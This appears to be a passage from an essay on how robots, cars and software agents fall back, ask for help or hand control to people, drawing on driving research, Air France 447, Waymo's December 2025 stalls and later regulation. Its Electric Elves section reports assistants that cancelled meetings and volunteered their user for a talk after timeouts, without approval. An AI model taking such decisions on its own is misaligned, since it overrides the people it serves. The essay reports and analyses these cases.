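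Asking has drawbacks, though. The number of possible combinations can grow exponentially with the number of goals, and in Fouilhé and colleagues' pilot study, people without special training often struggled to formulate questions. Somebody also has to be available to answer, and the soup may get cold while the diners discuss their options. A robot that asks about every small deviation will also soon annoy the cook.

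Supporters of fallback goals can reply that a human still decides, only earlier. People can consider routine cases in advance, when they have more time than they would while the robot waits with hot soup. If the household has agreed that the robot should put the soup on the counter when delivery is blocked, it doesn't need to ask again each evening.

This reply works for cases the household had in mind, but prior approval can mean little. Somebody had set or accepted the 2-metre tolerance in QQting's software, yet QQting, who relied on the robot's report, didn't know about it. The people who will live with the result should give the approval, or at least know about it. The approval should also state how far the robot may depart from the original goal and under what circumstances.

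People can build up such approvals gradually. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), a human trainer watches a system choose its goals and priorities in simulated search-and-rescue missions and can overrule it. Ripple-down rules store corrections as exceptions to earlier rules, so the trainer doesn't have to foresee every case at the start, but they do have to be watching when a new kind of case first comes up.

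If nobody has approved a fallback goal for a case, the planner can still search for one, as Pozanco and colleagues' method does, but it should propose the goal instead of acting on it. A designer probably wouldn't have listed "pass the soup through the serving hatch" as a fallback goal, but if the robot suggests it, the cook can agree in a couple of seconds.

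## Handing control to a human

When the household hasn't approved a fallback goal for a locked door, or the robot can't achieve the approved one, the robot can turn to a person. This can solve problems that planning can't, since the cook may have the key. But a person must be available and have enough time, a description of the situation, and a way to act. The system must also stay stable until that person has taken over.

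Any of these can be missing in the kitchen. The cook may not have heard the request. If the robot only sounds an alarm, the cook won't know that it is holding a full pot of hot soup. Even a cook who understands the problem can't drive the robot if the only controls are on an engineer's laptop. Until somebody has taken over, the robot must keep the pot level.

How much the robot needs from the person depends on what it asks for.

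| The robot asks for | Example | Who controls the robot | What the planner must learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "Is the dining-room door locked?" | The robot | The answer |
| Physical help | "Please unlock the dining-room door." | The robot | Whether the door is now open |
| Control | "Please steer me to the table." | The person | What the person changed, and when the robot may resume |

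Asking the cook a question takes a few seconds of their attention, and the robot stays responsible for the soup. Handing over control demands the most of the person, who has to understand the robot's position, load and controls all at once. The robot should ask for the least demanding kind of help that would produce a valid plan. For example, if unlocking the door would be enough, the robot should ask for that instead of asking someone to steer.

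### How quickly drivers take over

Most research on sudden handovers concerns cars that drive themselves until they need the driver. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took about three seconds on average to respond. They were slower if they were holding a phone or another device, or looking away from the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already taken over once in the same experiment, or if the request came with a sound or vibration.

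An average takeover time of three seconds is a poor basis for a time limit, because the slowest drivers need far longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency.

Drivers also take longer to steer steadily than to put their hands on the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. A designer who measures only how long drivers take to touch the wheel will miss most of that period.

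### The ten-second rule for cars

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep themselves in their lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When such a system needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand", and the following sequence begins:

1. The system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it normally may not stop the car.
2. Within four seconds, it must make the warning more insistent and add a vibration or something similar that the driver can feel.
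3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system starts an automatic stop, called a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began.

As an exception, the car may start the automatic stop immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes. If the system knows in advance that it will need the driver, for instance at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that it can still stop before reaching that point.

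The version in force since January 2023 contains this rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* summarises four supplements that the UN's vehicle forum adopted between 2023 and 2025, and mentions no change to the ten seconds. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum has since approved separate rules for fully autonomous driving systems.

The driver gets at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers 360 metres in that time. The system should then normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², so the car takes at least another nine seconds to stop. The driver can still take over while it brakes. Most drivers in the simulator studies would have responded by then, but the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's study would not.

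The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is able to respond. It must have detected at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it must warn the driver and then issue a transition demand within 15 seconds of the warning. When it issues the demand, it must also switch off any film or game on the car's own screens.

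But these checks can't confirm that the driver understands the situation. During a transition demand, the system may hand control to a driver who is holding the wheel and looking at the road. According to Merat and colleagues' figures, that driver's steering may stay unsteady for another half a minute.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had not been trained to do in these conditions.

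The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The faulty readings lasted only about a minute, but the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The autopilot disconnected because its data was no longer reliable, so this wasn't strictly a planning failure. But the handover lacked most of what a person needs to take control. Two qualified pilots were in their seats with working controls, but they had almost no time to prepare, and no on-screen message clearly indicated that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning made matters worse by stopping when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data, then starting again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

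The aircraft couldn't stop and wait, but it was flying steadily when the autopilot disconnected. It would probably have kept flying if the pilots had held its pitch and engine power roughly where they were, which doesn't require knowing the airspeed. A system that can't reach a safe state may still be able to hold a steady course for a short time while people work out what has happened.

### An office assistant that cancelled the wrong meetings

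Handovers can also fail slowly, when the person never answers. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Electric Elves, a team of software assistants their research group used for more than six months. Each person had an assistant named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

The first version learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask. Once Friday had asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in the meeting room waiting for a reply that never came. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday made the decision itself after five minutes without an answer. This helped, but it led to new failures:

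- One Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time limit expired.

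The time limit ended the waiting, but it did so by giving the decision to the agent, which was less able to make it than the human. Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a whole sequence of transfers of control in advance. They write H(5)A for "give the human five minutes, then let the agent decide". A sequence can also include an action D that allows more time for the decision, such as telling everyone that the meeting will start 15 minutes late.

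### Calculating when to take control back

To compare sequences, the researchers calculate the expected utility of each. Let EQ(t) be the expected quality of the decision if whoever has control makes it at time t, W(t) the cost of having kept others waiting until then, and P(t) the probability density of a decision at that moment. The expected utility is then:

EU = ∫ P(t) · [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

P and EQ change whenever control passes to someone else. For a sequence in which the human has until time T and the agent then decides at once, the formula becomes:

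EU = ∫₀ᵀ P_H(t) · [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) · [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

Suppose the kitchen robot has to decide where to leave the soup. The cook's decision would be worth 10 points and the robot's own 4, and each minute of waiting subtracts half a point. There is a 70 percent chance that the cook is nearby and will answer after one minute, and a 30 percent chance that the cook has gone out for half an hour.

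| Sequence | Cook nearby | Cook out | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot decides at once (A) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask and wait (H) | 9.5 | −5 | 5.15 |
| Ask, then decide after two minutes (H(2)A) | 9.5 | 3 | 7.55 |

The agent should take control back once the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of getting the human's decision instead of its own. Scerri and colleagues conclude that if each further minute of waiting does no more harm than the last, and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any other, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely. The robot in the example should not, because after two minutes of silence it can conclude that the cook is out.

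The model also explains why the five-minute limit sometimes worked. H(5)A does well when the agent's decision would be nearly as good as the user's, as for a small informal meeting, but very badly when the user's decision would be ten times better.

Buying time sets the clock back. If the agent buys v minutes at time s for a price c, the total cost of waiting until t becomes:

W(s) + [W(t − v) − W(s − v)] + c

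If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next minute of waiting does only as much harm as a minute did 15 minutes earlier, when nobody was sitting in the room. If every minute of waiting does the same harm, the agent incurs the penalty c for delaying and gains nothing. Delaying also helps little if the person will almost certainly answer soon or almost certainly won't answer at all. The assistant that delayed a meeting 50 times had failed to look ahead, because one longer delay would have annoyed people much less.

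How long people take to answer depends heavily on where they are. The researchers estimated that a user would take five minutes to answer at a workstation and an hour with a handheld device. They estimated two days for a decision about giving a talk. The later version of Friday therefore chose its sequence with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty, and changed the sequence when the user moved. Over several months it made thousands of decisions about when to ask, and Scerri and colleagues judged them consistently sensible. Users still wanted guarantees, so the researchers let them forbid particular actions or reserve certain decisions for themselves.

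The calculation is only as accurate as its estimates. A kitchen robot would have to guess how much the diners mind waiting, and it has less data to learn from than an assistant that schedules meetings every day. It can still decide, before it asks, how long to wait and what to do if nobody answers.

### Why the planner needs a report

After a person has helped, the world no longer matches the planner's description of it. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deals with this. A language model plans for two robots, one with an arm and one that carries a box. When the arm robot fails to find or grasp an object, the model can either have it try again or ask a remote operator for help. The operator steers the robot through the difficult step, then reports the result in ordinary language,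 such as having picked up a towel and put it on the other robot. The model uses that report to update its plan.

Without the report, the model would still record the towel as being on the floor. It might send the robot to look there and request help again when the search failed, although the towel was already in the box. Returning control is therefore a second handover, and this time the robot needs the account of the situation.

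Hasegawa and colleagues tested the system with 12 participants in a mock home containing six pieces of trash. The two robots had 25 minutes to bring the trash to a collection point. Each participant first operated both robots throughout, then helped only when asked, and finally watched them work alone.

| Condition | Pieces collected (average) | Easy pieces | Hard pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person operates both robots | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
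| Person helps on request | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Robots work alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Working alone, the robots never delivered anything. They often kept searching for an object they couldn't detect, or one they had dropped without noticing. These problems start as execution failures, but they leave the system as stuck as having no plan would. Help on request was significantly better than no help. It did not differ significantly from full operation, but with 12 people this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The gap was large for hard pieces.

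Human help did not always work. A few requests failed because the participant typed unclear instructions to the robot instead of steering it. Operators also made mistakes when putting objects into the box, which led to collisions between the robots. Someone who only occasionally takes over a robot gets little practice at it.

The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the report, because no group helped the robots without one. All participants also went through the conditions in the same order, so they had already steered the robots for nearly an hour when they began helping on request. The planner was o3, a language model from 2025. A newer model might escape some of the loops by itself, which would narrow the gap between robots that get help and robots that work alone.

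### Asking only when uncertain

Friday and the trash-collecting robots ask for help because they are stuck or expect a person to decide better. A robot may also ask when it has a plan but is unsure whether it is the one the person wants. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) give the example of a person telling a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. They say their system, KnowNo, was the first to use conformal prediction to decide when a robot that plans with a language model should ask for help.

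The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. Language models are often confidently wrong, so KnowNo first measures how far it can trust those scores:

1. The researchers collect several hundred example situations and mark the correct next step in each.
2. For each example, they calculate 1 − f, where f is the model's confidence in the correct step.
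3. They choose a threshold q so that a share of about 1 − ε of the examples have a value no higher than q. Here 1 − ε is the success rate the user wants.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the user wants a success rate of 85 percent, and in 85 percent of the examples the model gave the correct step a confidence of at least 0.2. The robot then keeps a set of every step that scores at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl. However bad the model's confidence scores are, the probability that the set contains the correct step is at least the success rate the user chose. Bad scores make the sets larger, so the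 robot asks more often.

In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the robot completed 74 percent of the tasks with KnowNo, against a target of 75 percent, and 38 percent when it never asked for help. But with KnowNo it asked for help at 58 percent of the steps and in 92 percent of the trials. With a simpler method, it completed 72 percent of the tasks and asked for help at 72 percent of the steps.

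The guarantee covers the choice of the next step. It assumes that the new situations resemble the examples, that people answer correctly, and that the robot can carry out what they choose. In tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo's plans were right 87 percent of the time against a target of 85 percent, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks.

KnowNo addresses a different problem from planning failure, since its robot usually has too many candidate steps and a stuck planner has none. But its fifth option is useful for both problems, because it lets the person supply the correct step when it isn't on the list. The kitchen robot needs the same help when its planner returns nothing.

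Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac give the language model earlier examples of reasoning about unclear instructions before it scores the options. They report fewer unnecessary questions while keeping the same kind of guarantee.

### Negotiating who does each step

In KnowNo, the human only answers questions. MICoBot, the system in Yu, Li and colleagues' *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), also lets people refuse, make suggestions or offer to do something themselves. It divides the steps of a household task between a robot and a person by comparing the effort each would need to do them.

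If the robot does a step, the system counts the expected time, including time lost to failed attempts. If the person does it, the system multiplies the expected time by α/p. Here α is the number of robot minutes that one minute of the person's time is worth, and p is the probability that the person will agree to help, which a language model estimates from the conversation so far. Suppose a step takes the person one minute and α is 2. If p is 0.5, the weighted time is 2/0.5 = 4 minutes, so a robot that expects to need three minutes should do the step itself. If the person has been keen to help and p is close to 1, the weighted time falls to about 2 minutes and the robot should ask. The system also treats statements such as "I'll do the ribbons" as constraints on who does which step.

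Yu and colleagues tested MICoBot with 18 people who sat on a couch and could help as much or as little as they liked. Each worked once with MICoBot and once with a language model that had the same information about the task but no tested estimate of what the robot could do. MICoBot completed 78 percent of the tasks, compared with 28 percent for the language model.

People also did more of the steps with MICoBot, 40 percent against 18 percent, so part of the improvement came from asking for help more often. Part also came from asking about the right steps, because MICoBot did better than a hypothetical system that assigned the same share of steps to a person at random, even though that system's robot never failed and its human never refused. The plain language model often assigned the robot steps it couldn't do.

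In one conversation, the robot used negotiation to turn a refusal into a smaller request. It asked a participant to open a package with scissors, and the participant replied that there were no scissors and that the robot should fetch them and open the package itself. The robot explained that it couldn't use scissors but offered to bring them, and the participant agreed to do the cutting.

Yu and colleagues count persuading a reluctant user as a success, and the share of requests that people accepted rose from 55 to 86 percent over a conversation. In a home, it matters why someone agrees, because a cook who carries the soup only because the robot keeps asking has taken on a chore they had good reason to refuse. MICoBot can also misunderstand people, as when one participant wanted to straighten the tissue paper in a gift box and the robot kept asking for help with the lid and the ribbons. It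 can't yet handle steps that the robot and the person must do at the same time, such as one holding the tape while the other cuts it.

### Sharing control

A person and a robot can also steer at the same time. In a common form of shared control, the robot blends the two commands:

u = α · u_R + (1 − α) · u_H

Here u_R is the robot's command, u_H is the person's, and α is now the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. The robot lowers α as it becomes less confident about where the person wants to go or how to get there. If the cook steers the robot towards the dining room with a joystick, the robot might correct small errors in a clear corridor but leave the steering to the cook near the door its planner had trouble with.

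When the planner finds no plan, the robot has no route to follow, so the cook should do all the steering. The robot can still keep the pot level and stop before hitting someone, because neither requires a route. This is much easier for the cook than controlling everything by hand.

Blending can fail when the cook and the robot disagree. If the cook steers left around a chair and the robot steers right, the average goes straight into the chair. The robot therefore has to check the blended command, even if it has already checked its own. Another approach avoids averaging by switching control one subtask at a time. Hasegawa and colleagues cite an early example by Heger and colleagues, which improved efficiency and reliability when several robots assembled a structure.

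Fading can also hide the handover from the person taking over. A driver who feels the wheel correcting itself may believe that the car is still driving. Regulation 157 allows the car to provide steering support after the lane-keeping system switches off, gradually reducing it so the driver gets used to steering again. But the car must show the driver that the system is off, and it may not switch automatically to another function that keeps driving the car.

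### The cost of asking too often

Every request takes someone's attention. If answering takes the cook a minute and saves the diners ten seconds, the robot shouldn't ask. Delays grow when one person supports many machines, as remote staff do for driverless taxis, because requests can arrive together and have to be answered in turn. Software agents can ask with almost no effort, so they can easily ask too much.

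A statistical guarantee doesn't determine how much asking is acceptable. KnowNo keeps the average number of options in its sets small, but this doesn't necessarily minimize the number of questions it asks, a goal Ren and colleagues leave to future work. How often the system needs help also depends on the planner. When they replaced their language model with GPT-3.5 in the office-kitchen task, the system still met its target success rate, but the share of cases in which it needed help rose from 67 to 86 percent. The success rate alone would not have shown that people were doing more of the work.

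People who have answered ten trivial questions may also ignore the eleventh. The robot can make fewer requests by combining them, such as asking the cook to unlock the door and hold it open instead of calling them back a minute later. It should also remember the answers. If the cook has said that nobody in the building has the key, the robot shouldn't ask about the door again that evening unless something has changed.

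## Driverless taxis that stop in the road

A driverless taxi has no driver on board to take over. When it can't continue its trip, it usually stops, and it may ask remote staff for advice. It therefore relies on two defaults at once, doing nothing and handing a decision to a human, and both have gone wrong on public roads.

### Where the car stops and who can help

Such a car tries to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of rules that the department adopted in April, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The department's older definition required only a "low-risk operating condition", which didn't have to be a stop.

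Both definitions leave out the harm a stopped car does by blocking the road. A car stopped in the only lane outside a fire station may be in a minimal risk condition, just as a car parked at the kerb is. But it is holding road space that other vehicles need, so it isn't in a safe state, however unlikely it is to crash.

The draft also distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. An assistant gives the car information or advice, or commands it to reach a minimal risk condition, while the car drives itself. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time.

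Waymo, which had about 3,000 driverless cars in six US cities in early 2026, uses assistants and says it has never used remote drivers. In a letter that the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) published, the company describes how a request works:

1. The car's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even though it could confidently go on.
2. The request goes to an available assistant with the right training. In most cases the software answers its own question before the assistant does.
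3. Otherwise the assistant replies, usually within seconds, for instance by suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The software decides whether to take the advice, and the assistant goes back to the pool to wait for another car.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. That number includes a separate team that handles crashes, police and towing. This team can also make a stopped car move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, though by February 2026 it had done so only in training.

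*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward Markey's office, found that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on those staff.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres, reaching roughly 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

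Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The car stopped the second time because one of its wheels was turning abnormally. The software still had not recognized that someone was under the car.

The car was designed to pull over after a collision, and it did. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But to pull over, the car has to drive using the same sensors and model as on the trip it was making, and a collision is a good reason to doubt both. If the car had done nothing after its first stop, it would have blocked the lane but not dragged the woman.

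California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the crash. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later.

The choice between staying put and pulling over remains open. Waymo told the senator in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a remote assistant has confirmed the collision. Pulling over is safe only if the car can reliably tell that nobody is trapped under or beside it.

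### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross. Cars waiting for that confirmation stopped in the road, just as they would have without a valid plan, although they had a plan and only needed someone to approve it.

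Waymo confirmed that a surge of these requests contributed to the stalls. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and the delays made congestion worse. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, Waymo (2026) put the surge at about 5 pm. Some cars stayed at their junctions until somebody answered their requests. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

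The surge doesn't explain every stall. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car in the way, more than two and a half hours before the requests piled up.

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of them. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote in its summary of a city hearing that staff or emergency crews had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases. The summary also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

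Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure" by the company and that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. Each car behaved roughly as its designers intended, but hundreds of them doing so on the same evening caused the problem.

### When every car asks at once

Waymo wrote in its letter that it forecasts requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to decide how many assistants it needs. That works as long as cars get stuck independently. If each of 829 cars needs help 1 percent of the time, about eight need it at any moment, and the chance that more than 70 do is practically zero. But a power cut can cause all of them to request help at the same time.

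Waiting times then rise abruptly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute they keep up, and most cars wait only briefly. At 160 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After 20 minutes it holds 400, and the next car to join will wait almost three minutes. A real queue would grow more slowly as it lengthened, because waiting cars don't send new requests. Even so, an increase in requests of less than a quarter can turn a wait of seconds into one of minutes.

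The cars seem to have had no time limit for such a wait. Waymo's cars are designed to find somewhere to pull over if they lose their connection to the remote staff. In December the connection worked but nobody was free to answer, and according to the company's filing, its cars wait until a remote assistant deals with the request. The software assistants that left colleagues sitting in a meeting room also had no time limit for waiting.

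Emergency workers were trying to reach Waymo at the same time. Police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers can call a company hotline to have a car moved. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same commission, reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line in total, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests had delayed both its remote assistance and its answers to the hotline.

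The emergency crews who might have moved the cars by hand were busy too. Dispatchers received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 percent more. A fleet that relies on emergency crews as its last resort will need them most when they are busy with other calls.

Some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law. Good advice to one car doesn't help if the car in front of it can't move. An assistant who handles one car at a time, then moves on to a car elsewhere in the city, can't easily see which to free first.

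Suspending the service didn't clear the streets either. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, when the cars still had to park or return to a depot through the dark junctions.

Waymo has since made two changes to address the surge. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a power cut so that cars there send requests less often. Both changes should help in another power cut, but they may do little after an earthquake, when blocked roads and lost phone connections could also stop the cars. Koopman told Insurance Journal (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that the company would handle an earthquake properly.

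### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

The city's filing gives times for three emergencies that evening in which a Waymo car got in the way.

| Crew sent at | Emergency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 pm | Fire at the substation | A car blocked the street. Firefighters moved it themselves so that more crews could get through. |
| 5:14 pm | Ambulance call near 7th Street | A disabled car stopped the ambulance on its way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. |
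| 5:32 pm | Building fire near Grant Avenue | The first crew arrived in four minutes, but a car blocked another unit. A dispatcher who was on hold with the hotline at 5:45 was still on hold at 5:53. |

In the third case, the city had messaged the companies at 5:32 and 5:37, telling them to keep their cars out of the area.

When a car blocks a fire crew, a crew member first tries to direct it with hand signals. If that doesn't work, they speak to the company through the car's outside microphone and loudspeaker. If remote staff can't move the car, the company may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. Every step takes someone away from the emergency, and most steps depend on the company, which is short of the staff needed to respond.

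On 8 July 2026, the US road-safety agency NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the previous months. Some cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had driven into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency didn't say how many incidents there were, and not all of the faults it listed are failures to find a plan. A car that drives past flares into a fire scene has failed to recognise what is in front of it. A better default for planning failure wouldn't help, because the planner has found a plan and is following it.

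### Why the counts disagree

Nobody knows how much delay the cars caused in December. The city identified 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Waymo's figure is 1,593 stops, almost 40 times as many, but the two sets of records measure different things, and both are unreliable for different reasons.

The city's count is probably too low, because it comes mainly from calls by the public and leaves out complaints that gave no location. Staff were busy with the emergency, and transit controllers said they knew of more blocked buses and trams than they had written down. The city has records of at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, while Waymo knew of two. In January, a Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled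 robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The existing records aren't enough to establish whether that is true.

Waymo's count overstates the number of stalls at dark signals. California's definition covers any stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help, and Waymo notes that its total may include cars that were stuck in traffic. The total also counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. Working out how many people each stop held up would require its location and length, which the city has asked the commission to make public.

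Neither count has a good comparison, because human drivers also block junctions when the lights fail and nobody counted how often they did. The rise from six reports to 42 shows that the power cut made driverless cars a bigger problem than usual, but it doesn't show whether they were a bigger problem than the same number of ordinary taxis would have been.

Companies also choose what to include in their reports. Cruise's first report to NHTSA on the 2023 crash omitted the dragging, and the company later admitted filing a false report. Regulators learned how the car had behaved only because there was a video.

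### What regulators did in 2026

In its July letter, NHTSA called the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare exceptions. The agency promised to meet the developers by the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers, but the letter set no new requirement. The accompanying announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, says the agency has started work on performance standards for driverless cars and on new safety guidance.

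Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to create national standards for keeping driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

States moved faster. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas, where robotaxis had also blocked first responders, will require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan.

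California has gone further than either. The rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) let the department limit how many cars a company operates, or where, how fast and in what weather they drive. Before that, the department's best-known response was to suspend a company's permit, as it did with Cruise. A limit on fleet size suits the December problem particularly well, because more cars can request help at once in a larger fleet.

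The state has also set time limits. California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a committee's analysis of a newer bill, describes two that follow from a 2024 law. Emergency officials must be able to reach a human at the company within 30 seconds, and the company must direct its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes. The dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call waited about a hundred times the 30-second limit.

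The newer bill, SB 1246, became law on 30 September 2026. According to a summary by the news organisation CalMatters, companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once, and must send local technicians immediately after a crash or a request from emergency officials. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that local authorities will be able to fine a company up to $10,000 if its car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, and that the requirements for remote drivers and local support start in 2028.

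The capacity rule most directly addresses the cause of the December backlog, but its effect depends on what counts as the largest number of requests for help. If companies plan for their busiest ordinary Saturday, a power cut will overwhelm them again. They also need enough people to answer the requests, since a good connection doesn't help a car if nobody is free.

The fine would have covered few of the December cases. It might have applied to the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. It probably wouldn't have applied at the substation, where firefighters moved the car themselves. It probably also wouldn't have applied to a tram or bus that a Waymo car held up for 41 minutes, because public transport isn't an emergency service. When a crew quickly moves a car out of its way, it does the company's work, and the 30-minute threshold then spares the company a fine.

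Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected in April to the bill as it then stood, calling it rigid and prescriptive. The foundation preferred rules that set a required level of performance and let companies decide how to reach it. The limits of 30 seconds and two minutes are rules of that kind, but the requirement for local technicians prescribes a method, so a company that could reliably move every stuck car remotely would still have to send someone.

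At the city's hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the December disruption and agreed that first responders shouldn't have to move its cars. But in its filing to the commission, it argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that called for new state rules, because its cars had recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases. The city wants companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to rehearse them with local agencies. The city's position seems stronger, because a high success rate per junction didn't prevent the backlog.

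### The cost of carrying on

A regulator who punishes every stop could push companies towards cars that drive on when they shouldn't. Waymo reports, from its own comparison, that in its first 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. If that is even roughly right, taking the cars off the road to prevent stalls would probably lead to more injuries, assuming human drivers made the same trips instead.

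That crash figure isn't enough to decide how readily a car should stop. It doesn't show how much of the safety comes from stopping when in doubt, and it leaves out harm without a collision, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

For a single dark junction, the trade-off is easier to write down. Let p be the probability that the car has made a mistake that an assistant would correct, H the harm if it drives on regardless, w the expected wait in minutes, and c the harm per minute of standing there. Asking is worthwhile if:

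p · H > c · w

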